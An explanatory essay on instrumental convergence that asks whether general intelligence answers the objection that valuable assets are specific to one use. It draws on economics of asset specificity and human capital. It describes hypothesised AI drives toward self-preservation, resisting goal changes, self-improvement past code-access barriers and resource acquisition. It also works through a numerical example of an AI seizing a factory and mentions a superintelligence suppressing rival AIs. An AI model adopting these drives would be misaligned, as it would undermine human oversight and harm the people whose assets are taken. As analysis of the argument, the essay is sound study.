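# General intelligence as the most transferable asset in the instrumental convergence argument

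## Specific assets, general skill and the goals most agents share

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as resources, intelligence or survival, help with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake), so agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. The claim is central to arguments about the safety of advanced AI. If it is true, people can predict some of an AI system's behavior without knowing its final goals, including that it will want resources that people also want.

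One objection from economics is that many valuable assets are specific, meaning they are worth a great deal in one use or relationship and much less outside it. Agents with different goals may therefore not want the same things, and taking things from their present holders may gain them little. One reply is that intelligence is not specific in this way. It resembles the skills from what the economist Gary Becker, in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), called general training, as opposed to training useful to only one employer. Such skills raise a worker's output in many firms and keep their value when she moves. The reply is a reconstruction that joins two literatures, since Becker wrote about machinists, doctors and wages, and the philosophers of instrumental convergence wrote about possible minds.

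### Bostrom's thesis

The standard statement of instrumental convergence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He built on two papers of 2008 by Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom claims that several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

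- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can usually do more for a goal that reaches into the future.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to go on working for its present final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions, whatever the decisions are for.
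- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time are raw material for nearly every project.

Under the companion orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals might be. A very capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't imply wisdom or good values. Similarly, general skill, or general intelligence, is the ability to predict, plan, solve problems and learn across many kinds of task.

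The objection from specific assets applies most directly to resource acquisition. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could process basic resources to serve almost any goal. That is plausible for free energy and raw matter, but much less so for a car plant or a customer list. He concedes that agents without the technology to convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure may often find it not worthwhile to acquire more. Such an agent deals with wealth in the forms people have already given it, and many of those forms are specific to particular uses.

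His formulation also conflates two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things would help to realise a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the rest to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that, to support fears of catastrophe, the argument needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue such things to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

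### How economists measure specificity

The idea of a specific asset comes from the economics of the firm, especially the work of Oliver Williamson, who gave a Nobel Prize lecture on the subject in 2009. He measured an asset's specificity by how far its owner can redeploy it to other uses and users without losing productive value. Edward Snyder's *Asset Specificity* (2024) gives the example of an iPhone plug, which is worth little to someone with an Android phone because it doesn't fit.

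The classic industrial case is Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies that greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to supply General Motors. Benjamin Klein (2009) explains in *Asset specificity and holdups* that car bodies have no spot market, so if General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched the new capacity to other carmakers immediately and without cost. The plant was worth much more inside the relationship than outside it.

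*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a numerical example of the loss. The owner of a printing press leases its services to a publisher for $5,500 a day and pays $1,500 a day to run it, which leaves $4,000. If he moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. Economists call the $3,000 difference the quasi-rent, the part of an asset's value that is lost when the asset goes to its next-best use.

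Dividing an asset's value in its next-best use by its value in its present use, instead of subtracting one from the other, gives a transfer ratio that can be compared across very different assets. A fully general asset has a ratio of 1 and a fully specific one a ratio of 0. If moving the press is the only alternative, its ratio is 1,000 divided by 4,000, or 0.25.

If a second publisher at the same site would pay up to $3,500 a day, that leaves $2,000 after running costs, and the ratio doubles to 0.5. The machine is the same, so specificity depends on who else is around to use a thing as well as on the thing itself. Klein and colleagues find the same pattern in the printing trade, where newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. One possible reason is that book printing is less urgent, so a press anywhere in the United States will do, whereas a newspaper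 needs a nearby press immediately.

Economists care about quasi-rents mainly because they give people a reason to act in bad faith. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down towards $3,500, knowing that the owner has no better alternative. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why firms buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. The objection to instrumental convergence depends only on the measurement of quasi-rents, not on their theory of the firm.

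The best measurements of how specific ordinary business assets are come from bankruptcies. In a US Chapter 11 case, a firm keeps operating but must report what its assets would fetch in a liquidation. Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, collected these reports for 2000 to 2018. In the average industry, property, plant and equipment would fetch 35 percent of book value after depreciation, with a range from over 60 percent in transportation services to under 10 percent in personal services. The average for inventory was 44 percent.

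These percentages are not quite transfer ratios, because they divide by what the asset cost rather than what it earns in place. Kermani and Ma considered dividing by earnings but decided against it, since a firm's assets produce earnings together and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. They note that this ratio could be even lower, because value in use often exceeds replacement cost. So the objection has a sound factual basis, at least for machines and buildings.

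Recovery rates were lower in industries whose assets were harder to transport, more customised or quicker to wear out. These traits accounted for nearly 40 percent of the variation between industries, and the estimates imply that equipment with none of them would recover about its full value. This is relevant to the reply from general skill, because skill has no freight cost, but people can customise it to one job and it can go out of date.

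### Becker on who pays for training

Human capital is the skill, knowledge and health that raise people's future income. Becker asked why a firm in a competitive labour market would train workers whom other firms could then hire away. His answer depends on whether the training is useful at other firms.

Suppose a worker produces 100 a year and earns 100 because firms compete for her. A year of training costs 30 and raises her output to 130 the following year. For simplicity, she works only these two years and the interest rate is zero.

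Suppose first that the training is general, so that she would produce 130 in any firm. Her employer might pay the 30 and hope to get it back by paying her only 115 in the second year. But a rival can offer her 120 and still gain 10, and firms will keep outbidding each other until her wage reaches 130. The employer would recover nothing, so it will not pay for the training. According to Daron Acemoglu's *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9* (2024), economists before Becker tended to conclude that competitive markets would supply too little general training. Becker pointed out that because the worker collects the whole gain, she has a reason to bear the whole cost, which she does by accepting a wage of 70 while she trains.

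Specific training raises her output to 130 in this firm and leaves it at 100 everywhere else. No rival will pay her more than 100. If the firm paid the full cost and then paid her the market wage, it would collect the 30, but she would lose nothing by leaving, and her departure would destroy the investment. If she paid the full cost and then earned 130, the firm would lose nothing by dismissing her, and she would fall back to 100. Becker's solution is that they share. Where *a* is the share of the return that the firm collects, it also pays a share *a* of the cost, and the training wage is

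untrained output − (1 − *a*) × cost of training.

With an equal split, the worker earns 85 during training and 115 afterwards. After training, quitting would cost her 15 and dismissing her would cost the firm 15, so both have a reason to continue her employment.

| | General training | Specific training, cost split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Output here after training | 130 | 130 |
| Output in other firms after training | 130 | 100 |
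| Wage during training | 70 | 85 |
| Wage after training | 130 | 115 |
| Transfer ratio of the training | 1 | 0 |

The ratio in the last row is the output that training adds elsewhere divided by the output it adds here, which is 30/30 for general training and 0/30 for specific training. It covers only the gain from training; even after specific training, the worker can still produce 100 of her 130 elsewhere. Most real training falls in between, and Becker treats it as the sum of a general part and a specific part. If the worker could produce 120 elsewhere, 20 of the gain would be general and 10 specific, for a ratio of two-thirds, and the firm would help to pay only for the specific part. Becker quotes an earlier, extreme example from Alfred Marshall of a head clerk whose knowledge is so specific to one business that his departure might injure it by several times his salary, though he could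 probably not get half that salary elsewhere.

Becker's best illustration was the US military, which paid for much of its personnel's training and did not match civilian wages afterwards. Re-enlistment was lowest among people with general skills that civilian employers could use, and well over 90 percent of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Missile crews, whose skills were specific to the military, had little to offer civilian employers and were more likely to stay.

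The result about who pays for training is less secure than the distinction between general and specific skills. Acemoglu points out that firms often do pay for general training. German employers bore large net costs for apprentices in the 1990s, temporary-help agencies train willing applicants at their own expense, and consulting firms pay new MBAs well while teaching them largely general skills. He attributes this to frictions in real labour markets. A worker who could produce 130 in any firm may get an outside offer of only 115, and the gap gives her employer a return on the training. The training's transfer ratio is one half measured by wages and 1 measured by output. Output is the better measure for an agent that means to use its skill rather than sell it.

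### Two forms of the objection

The objection to instrumental convergence comes in two forms, and a reply that works against one may do nothing against the other.

According to the different-needs objection, agents with different goals need different specific assets, so they do not converge on the same ones. If one AI system wants to make paperclips and another wants to calculate the digits of pi, a wire-drawing mill is close to ideal for the first and nearly useless to the second, which needs computer chips. Both systems "seek resources", but that gives no reason to expect them to compete for the mill.

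The closest published work to this objection is a formal result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He treats power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and asks which positions an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose. Almost any agent prefers a position that extends its options in every direction. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might have this effect, but warns that this involves "quite a bit of idealization", since it assumes that generic resources help with any goal.

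Where neither position dominates, the prediction can fail. An agent might face ten possible outcomes and a choice between two kinds of power. One lets it rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible will rule out the terrible one, which gives it an expected value of 1, compared with 11/12 from boosting a perfect one. An agent that cares about only one outcome will boost it, which gives an expected value of 1/4 rather than 1/9. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose when we know almost nothing about their goals. His agents differ in the shape of their preferences, not in the machinery they need, so the result doesn't establish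 the different-needs objection, but it does show that agents can want different kinds of power. He also thinks convergence predicts choices much better for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

According to the lost-value objection, an agent could use other people's assets but would not gain by taking them. Suppose seizing something costs the agent the equivalent of $2,000 a day in conflict and lost cooperation. An asset that yields $4,000 a day anywhere is worth seizing. The printing press yields $4,000 a day where it stands but only $1,000 once moved, so a thief who had to move it would lose $1,000 a day.

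The loss depends largely on the thief having to move the press. If the thief could take over the site, keep the publisher as a customer and run the press as before, little value would be lost. Kermani and Ma similarly note that their figures cover assets sold separately from the people and organisation around them, and that assets transferred with both would be worth about as much as they are in current use. The lost-value objection is therefore strongest where an asset's value depends on people who can refuse to deal with a new holder.

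Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis into two halves, and each form bears on a different one. Different needs cast doubt on whether specific assets are useful for a wide range of goals. Lost value casts doubt on whether agents who would find them useful would pursue them. Thorstad's own worry is that agents have other values that hold them back. That worry is separate from both forms and would remain even if every asset had a transfer ratio of 1.

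### Three kinds of transfer

Saying that general skill "transfers" can mean that it works on other tasks (transfer between domains), that it serves other final goals (transfer between goals), or that it can pass to another holder (transfer between owners).

An asset can transfer between goals, domains or owners, and it may transfer in one of these ways without the others. Skill at picking locks covers a single domain but serves a burglar, a rescuer and a locksmith equally well, so it transfers between goals and hardly at all between domains. Money passes between owners and serves most goals. A broad and quick human mind works in many domains and would serve whatever its possessor wanted, but she cannot hand it to anyone else. This is why human capital cannot be sold the way a press can, and Becker builds on it when he observes that nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person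 who has it. Software may be different. Bostrom imagines advanced software agents that download skills from one another.

Economists make a similar distinction about assets. Peter Klein's *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007) compares Williamson's notion of asset specificity with Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward's notion of plasticity. An asset is plastic if its user may choose among a wide range of legitimate uses for it, and specific to the extent that it loses value when redeployed. An in-house research laboratory might be both, able to work on dozens of projects for its own firm but worth little to any other.

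The distinction also limits how much the comparison with Becker can support. Becker calls training general when it is useful to many employers. A doctor's training is general because many hospitals want it, even though it would be useless in a steel mill, and the doctor has the same aims at every hospital. His theory doesn't require a skill to work across unrelated tasks or to serve an agent with alien goals. Support for transfer between goals has to come from the orthogonality thesis, and support for transfer between domains has to come from evidence about how skills carry over.

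If an agent could use the same ability to make paperclips, calculate pi or run a seized factory, the different-needs objection would not apply to that ability. The agent might also recover some of the value that the lost-value objection counts as gone. The question is whether general skill transfers fully enough for the objection to fail.

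## The case that general skill answers the objection

According to the reply, a wire-drawing mill is indeed nearly useless to an agent that calculates pi, but both that agent and a paperclip maker can use the ability to get whatever they need, and this ability is general skill. The reply has four steps.

1. General skill, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence, serves any final goal, because pursuing a goal means choosing actions for their effects.
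2. This skill can produce or acquire the specific assets that a goal calls for. An agent that needs a mill can design one, buy one, or find work that pays for one.
3. Software can move to a new task at little cost. Hauling a printing press away destroys much of its value, and a worker may need a year to learn a new trade, but a program can start on different work almost at once.
4. So agents have reason to seek the same ability to make specific assets, even where they have no reason to seek the same assets.

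Step 3 is needed because the work changes even though the agent's final goal stays the same. Making paperclips takes some metallurgy, some purchasing, some contract law and a good deal of machine repair. If the agent had to acquire each of these skills separately, they would be specific assets, and the objection would apply to them too.

### Why prediction can serve any goal

The first step depends on separating an agent's beliefs from its goals. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro explains that the rational agent of economic theory has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a separate set of probabilities, which express what it believes. An agent can therefore improve its beliefs without changing its goals, and better beliefs would help it whatever its goals were.

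Some real systems have this structure. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe PlaNet, an agent that learns one model to predict the results of its actions and another to predict reward. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts the result of each with the first model, and scores those results with the second. If an engineer replaced only the reward model, the same predictions would serve a different goal. Ngo and colleagues also warn that if the reward model is biased, better predictions may only make an agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

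PlaNet supports transfer between goals, but only inside the environment it has learned. The reply requires prediction that also works in a steel plant or a courtroom. Ngo and colleagues define artificial general intelligence similarly, as AI whose reasoning, memory and planning are general enough to match or beat people at many kinds of real work, such as writing software or running a company. Their definition describes the kind of system the reply requires but does not show that one exists.

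### Omohundro's self-improvement drive

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that goal-seeking systems of any design will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He explained why in a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A powerful system can change its own software or hardware, and such a change affects everything it does afterwards, so a more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning improves its performance "forever".

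Suppose, as an invented example, that a chess robot wins 10 games a day and has 1,000 days left. It can stop playing for 100 days to rewrite its search algorithm, after which it will win 12 a day. The rewrite gives it 900 × 12 = 10,800 wins instead of 10,000. If it waits until only 500 days remain, the rewrite gives it 400 × 12 = 4,800 wins instead of 5,000. The rewrite increases its total only if more than 600 days remain. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes the same point about timing. An efficiency improvement uses resources once and brings benefits over the system's lifetime, so earlier improvements are worth more. An agent with a short job and no interest in anything later has much less reason to improve itself.

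Self-modification is also risky, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals might lead it to work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects systems to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before they modify themselves. He doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code, since a sufficiently intelligent one would treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

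The argument supports self-improvement well, but it supports convergence on general skill less strongly. A better chess search algorithm is a specific asset. In the talk, Omohundro speaks of a system improving the rate at which it can learn "within its domain". A chess robot and a theorem prover might both improve themselves for years and end up with no new skill in common.

Omohundro's account of vulnerabilities fills part of this gap. A vulnerability is anything that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, an agent might prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It would keep driving around the loop, using time and energy to end up where it started. This is a waste whatever else the agent wants, so every self-improving agent has some reason to remove circular preferences. Omohundro expects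 such repairs to make systems with very different designs more like the rational agent of economic theory.

Consistent preferences and sensible beliefs are useful in any domain, but an agent could have both and know nothing about metallurgy. Omohundro's example of a chess machine that wants to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space, assumes a much broader skill. A machine that can only play chess might have the same reason to want a spaceship, but it would have no way to build one. His argument about drives cannot settle whether AI skill spreads so widely, which is an empirical question.

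### Bostrom on cognitive enhancement

Bostrom's case for cognitive enhancement starts from decisions instead of self-modification, and covers information as well as reasoning. In the formal models he cites, the value of information is the expected value of the best decision with the information minus the expected value of the best decision without it. Suppose iron ore worth $100 is at one of two sites, with equal odds, and a paperclip maker can choose only one site. Its expected gain is $50 without a survey and $100 with an accurate one, so the survey is worth up to $50. Information never has negative value in these models, because the agent can ignore it. It has no value if it would not change any decision, so the survey is worth nothing to the pi calculator.

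Nearly every agent wants some information, but different agents want different facts, so information is often a specific asset. Skill at finding facts is useful to agents in general, though Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that can rely on expert advice.

Bostrom makes his strongest claim about a special case, an agent that has fairly unbounded final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. He argues that such an agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. A goal is unbounded if the agent can never achieve enough of it, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Being first could give the agent a decisive advantage, enough to shape the future of Earth-originating life and accessible cosmic resources to suit its preferences.

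This case supports the reply less than it first appears to, because an agent with that much power would probably also have the mature technology that makes specific assets matter least. For less capable agents, which must use what people have already built, Bostrom offers only the more modest claim that better thinking tends to help.

The special case also introduces competition, because only one agent can be first, whereas an agent can get better at planning without making another worse at it. The same concern appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence, whatever its goals, would improve itself to find better solutions to all its other problems. They also expect it to stop humans from building rival superintelligences, since it might have to share the universe's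 resources with those rivals.

### Money, energy, matter, computing power and skill

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate convergence with drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to refuel. The objection from specific assets applies here too, because a diesel lorry and an electric car cannot use the same pump. But both drivers need energy in some form, and both can pay for it with the same money.

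Money is a general asset because it lets its holder use other people's skill. Omohundro's chess robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and could use the books without knowing how to write them. But money works only where somebody is willing to sell. It cannot buy a machine that nobody has invented, or the loyalty of a customer who refuses to deal with the buyer.

Energy and matter don't depend on anyone's consent in this way. Omohundro lists four basic physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work. All computation and building use them. But a paperclip maker can do little with sunlight if it has no solar panels, or with iron ore if it cannot smelt it.

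Computing power is useful for any goal that requires calculation. A software agent's skill also depends on it, so an agent that wants more skill will often want more computing power. Bostrom notes that extra computing resources could let a superintelligence run faster or for longer.

Unlike money and fuel, skill is not used up when an agent applies it. It also changes how much other assets are worth. Bostrom points out that the value of resources depends on what can be done with them using the available technology. Matter in a distant solar system is worth nothing to an agent that cannot reach it. If the agent could build one self-replicating probe, it might gain access to a large part of the observable universe for the cost of building and launching that probe. An agent that is better at research and engineering is more likely to find such technology.

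The same reasoning suggests that skill can raise an asset's transfer ratio. Suppose a wire mill is worth 100 a day for making wire but only 2 a day to the pi calculator, as scrap. If the pi calculator learned to turn the mill's motors into cooling pumps for its computers, the mill might be worth 30 a day to it. The ratio would rise from 0.02 to 0.3, though the mill it started with was the same. The printing press's ratio rose similarly when a second publisher appeared nearby, but the mill's would rise because of its user's knowledge.

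*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts some of this into a formal model. The model divides a universe into regions, and the agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each. Having more resources never makes the agent worse off, and a resource has positive value whenever the agent's best strategy includes an action that requires it. Resources can include technology, which the model represents as access to actions that turn some resources into others.

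The model supports the second step of the reply, since it treats the ability to make things as something worth acquiring. But it gives no reason to prefer general abilities to specific ones. A paperclip maker might acquire wire-drawing technology while a pi calculator acquired chip-making technology, and both would fit the model. The agent in the model always picks the best available strategy, so the model cannot show how much an ordinary agent would gain from planning better.

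### Three agents with the same skill

Suppose three agents have the same general skill. One makes paperclips and has a wire-drawing mill. Another calculates pi and has chips that only multiply very long numbers. The third counts the sand on a beach and has a machine that photographs and counts grains.

The table shows what each asset would be worth for each goal, relative to its worth in its present use. For general skill, making paperclips counts as the present use. All the numbers are invented.

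| Asset | Making paperclips | Calculating pi | Counting sand | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire-drawing mill | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Multiplication chips | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Grain-counting machine | 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| General skill | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose an entry of 1 stands for $100 a day, and the agents can buy any item for $7 a day. None of them will buy another's machine, because no machine is worth more than $5 a day outside its present use. Now suppose they can also pay $7 a day for a 10 percent improvement in general skill, and that the value of the skill rises in proportion. The improvement is worth $10 a day to the paperclip maker, $9 to the pi calculator and $8 to the sand counter, so all three buy it.

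Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose work Ngo and colleagues summarise, use a related measure. They define a situation's power as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and prove that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to high-power situations. In the table, general skill averages 0.9 across the three goals, while no machine averages more than 0.37.

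The bottom row assumes that skill transfers easily between tasks, which is what the reply has to prove. If adapting paperclip-making skill to counting sand took as long as learning to count sand from scratch, the row might read 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the improvement would be worth only $1 a day to the other two agents. The example also assumes that more skill always adds value in proportion. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" suggests a limit on how much skill agents would seek. An agent should move resources towards whichever part of itself adds most to its goals, until an extra unit adds the same amount everywhere. For example, a sand-counting agent that already plans very well but has only one slow camera would gain more from a second camera than from better planning.

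### What the reply does to each objection

The different-needs objection fails if general skill serves any goal, can produce or acquire specific assets, and transfers easily between tasks. Agents that want different machines would then still share a reason to seek the skill that gets them those machines.

Convergence on general skill does not by itself show that AI systems would compete with people, because one agent's skill takes nothing from another's. Any conflict would be over the physical inputs that skill is used on. All three machines in the example contain metal and silicon and run on electricity. If the agents can build such machines themselves, each has a use for the same basic inputs, and so do people. On this reply, then, agents converge on materials, energy and computing power rather than on the finished assets made from them.

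The lost-value objection is harder to answer, because it fails only if skill can rebuild what taking an asset destroys. Suppose an AI system could seize a paperclip factory that earns $100 a day with its present staff and customers. After the seizure, many of them leave and the factory earns $25. The conflict also costs the system $50 a day, so it loses $25 a day overall. Now suppose the system spends $10 a day using its skill to replace the missing staff, suppliers and customers. If this restores $60 of the lost $75, the seizure brings in 25 + 60 − 10 − 50 = $25 a day and is worth doing. If it restores only $20, the system still loses $15 a day. The seizure breaks even when skill restores $35.

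But great skill can make seizing a factory both profitable and unnecessary, because an agent that can rebuild most of a factory's value may also be able to build its own. If a new factory would earn $100 a day and cost $40 a day, the agent would make $60 a day by building and only $25 by seizing. Seizing might still be better if building took too long. Omohundro argues that agents prefer to get resources quickly, both to use them for longer and to keep others from taking them first.

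Holders can also make a resource permanently useless to anyone who seizes it. Omohundro describes a defence he calls "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its free energy so that only it holds the key, which it throws away if a stronger system takes over. The stronger system would therefore have a reason to trade instead. Free energy normally has a transfer ratio close to 1, and this defence would cut it to 0. If the scrambling were unbreakable, no amount of general skill would let the attacker use the energy.

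In the formal model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, agents trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more that way than by force or other means. Skill can shift this comparison in either direction, because it makes assets easier to take and repair but also makes the agent a more productive trading partner and may help weaker parties defend what they have. The lost-value objection therefore still holds where skill restores too little of the lost value, or where it improves the alternatives to taking more than it improves taking.

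### How a narrow skill can serve many goals

An agent may not need general skill to pursue an unusual goal, because a narrow skill can earn money to buy whatever else the goal requires. A doctor who wants a sailing boat can treat patients and pay a boatbuilder instead of learning carpentry. What Becker calls general training serves workers' private goals in the same way, through the wages it earns.

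An AI system that could only translate documents might similarly sell translations and use the fees to buy wire, chips or cameras, if it rather than its owner kept the money. Ngo and colleagues list acquiring tools and resources, for example by earning money, among the subgoals that would help with many final goals. The translation skill would therefore be useful for many goals without having to work on unrelated tasks.

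This route works only if somebody wants the service and somebody else is willing to sell what the agent needs. The agent must also plan well enough to know what to buy, or hire someone who does, so it still needs some broader judgment. If a thousand copies of the same program offer translations, competition may push the fee down towards the cost of running one. The translator would then earn much less for the same skill, while a generally skilled agent could move to better-paid work.

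## The case that skills are tied to particular work

In the example of the three agents, general skill was assumed to keep at least 80 percent of its value when an agent switched from paperclips to pi or sand. Some research in labour economics and psychology suggests that this figure is too high. On this view, "general skill" is a name for a bundle of particular skills. Each may be useful in many kinds of work, but a person or machine has them in a particular mix that suits some work much better than other work.

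### A model in which every skill is general

Good examples of firm-specific skill are hard to find. Knowing where the restrooms are, or whom to ask to get something done, is useful in only one firm, but such knowledge is minor. Yet in many studies of pay, a year with the same employer raises earnings nearly as much as a year of work experience in general. To explain this effect, Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, proposed a model in which every skill is useful in many firms, but each firm gives the skills different weights.

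His example is a small Silicon Valley company that sells tax software. Its managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many other employers want each of these skills, but few want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who leaves will probably find a job that uses only part of what she knows. In the published version, *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2009), the skills are programming, economics and accounting, and there may be only one firm that wants workers trained in all three.

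With two skills, *A* and *B*, and a job that puts weight *w* on the first, a worker produces

output = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *B*.

Suppose a worker has 10 units of *A* and 2 of *B*, and moves from a job where *w* is 0.8 to one where it is 0.3. Her output falls from 8.4 to 4.4. A worker with 10 units of *A* and 8 of *B* who makes the same move falls only from 9.6 to 8.6.

| Skills (*A*, *B*) | Output where *w* = 0.8 | Output where *w* = 0.3 | Transfer ratio |
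|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 0.52 |
| 10, 8 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 |

The loss from moving is the change in the weight multiplied by the gap between the two skills, which is 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the first worker and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the second. The loss is zero if the jobs have the same weights or the worker is equally good at both skills. It can also be negative. The first worker would produce 9.2 if she moved to a job where *w* was 0.9.

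The last row shows why a worker might choose an uneven mix. The worker with 6 and 6 has the same total as the worker with 10 and 2 and loses nothing by moving, but she produces much less in the first job. In Lazear's model, workers choose how much of each skill to learn before they know whether they will stay, so the choice depends on how likely they are to stay. Suppose learning *A* units of the first skill costs *A*²/2, and likewise for *B*, and that *A* has a weight of 0.8 in the present job and 0.5 in the average job elsewhere. A worker with a 90 percent chance of staying will learn 0.77 of *A* and 0.23 of *B*, and her transfer ratio will be 0.76 if she has to move to an average job. A worker with a 10 percent chance of staying will learn 0.53 and 0.47, and her ratio will be 0.97.

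Lazear simulated the model to see whether it could produce effects as large as those in the pay studies. When the weights varied evenly between 0 and 1 and workers had a 30 percent chance of staying, the gain from staying with one employer was only a tenth of the gain from experience. When every firm used only one of the two skills and workers had a 90 percent chance of staying, the ratio was nine-tenths. The model can match the studies, but only if jobs differ about as much as possible.

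As with the printing press, the loss also depends on the other offers available. If the worker with 10 and 2 has a second offer from a firm where *w* is 0.6, she produces 6.8 instead of 4.4, and her ratio rises from 0.52 to 0.81. Lazear infers that the same skills are more general in a market with many employers. The model also suggests a reason besides Acemoglu's market frictions why firms pay for training that looks general. The software company has to pay for part of its managers' Java lessons because they may never find another job that uses Java alongside tax law.

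### Goals in place of jobs

Lazear's model is about employees, but it also applies to AI systems if final goals take the place of jobs. Let *A* be mechanical engineering and *B* be mathematics, and suppose that engineering has a weight of 0.8 in making paperclips and 0.3 in calculating pi. An agent with a skill of 10 in engineering and 2 in mathematics would be good at making paperclips and about half as good at calculating pi.

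The different-needs objection applies again here, this time to skill itself. Suppose that acquiring one more unit of either skill takes resources that would otherwise add 0.5 to an agent's output. A unit of engineering adds 0.8 to the paperclip maker's output and 0.3 to the pi calculator's, while a unit of mathematics adds 0.2 and 0.7. Both agents will seek intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the paperclip maker will acquire only engineering and the pi calculator only mathematics.

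Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, which makes this worse. An agent that is sure of keeping its goal resembles a worker who is sure of keeping her job, and in Lazear's model that worker invests most unevenly in her skills. The comparison is imperfect, because an agent with one goal may still face many kinds of task, as the paperclip maker does, and so have a reason to be fairly good at all of them. How uneven its skills become therefore depends on how varied those tasks are.

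### What workers lose when they change jobs

Workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own provide a rough test of how well human skills transfer to other work. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) followed the quarterly earnings of a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986. They compared 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed, all of whom had been with the same firm for at least six years. To separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals, they looked at people whose firms had shrunk by more than 30 percent from their peak in the late 1970s.

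Six years after leaving, those workers were still earning 25 percent less than they would have otherwise, and their earnings had recovered little after the third year. Manufacturing workers who found jobs in their old industry earned 20 percent less than expected, those who moved to another manufacturing industry earned 18 percent less, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less.

Lazear's model predicts the extra loss outside manufacturing if service jobs weight skills differently from factory jobs. Workers who moved into manufacturing earned 34 percent less than expected, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that factories paid better. However, few people made that move, and the estimate is imprecise.

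The earnings losses of people who stayed in the same industry are harder to attribute to skill, since their new jobs presumably used a similar mix of skills. Their old employer may have paid more than the market rate, in which case their wages would fall even if they were just as able. Jacobson and colleagues could not determine the cause. They also found that workers' earnings grew no faster after the layoff than they would have in the old job, which fits poorly with the idea that the workers had lost specific skills and were learning new ones.

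A German study measures skill more directly, by what people do at work. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, used surveys in which about 30,000 employees at a time reported which of 19 tasks, such as repairing, selling, teaching and planning, they performed. From these answers they calculated the distance between each pair of 64 occupations, which is 0 if the two have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Paper processing and printing were the closest pair, at 0.002, and banking and unskilled construction work were the furthest apart.

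They then matched these distances to social security records of more than 100,000 West German men between 1975 and 2001. The men moved to similar occupations much more often than they would have by chance. Among university graduates, the correlation between wages before and after a move was 0.37 for the most similar tenth of moves and about 0.15 for the most distant tenth.

Gathmann and Schönberg estimate that a graduate who loses his job after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3 percent of his wage if he found work in a similar occupation and 30.1 percent if he found work in a distant one. They calculated these figures from a model fitted to men whose plants had closed. The figures leave out any loss from a job that suits the man less well for other reasons, so the true losses may be larger.

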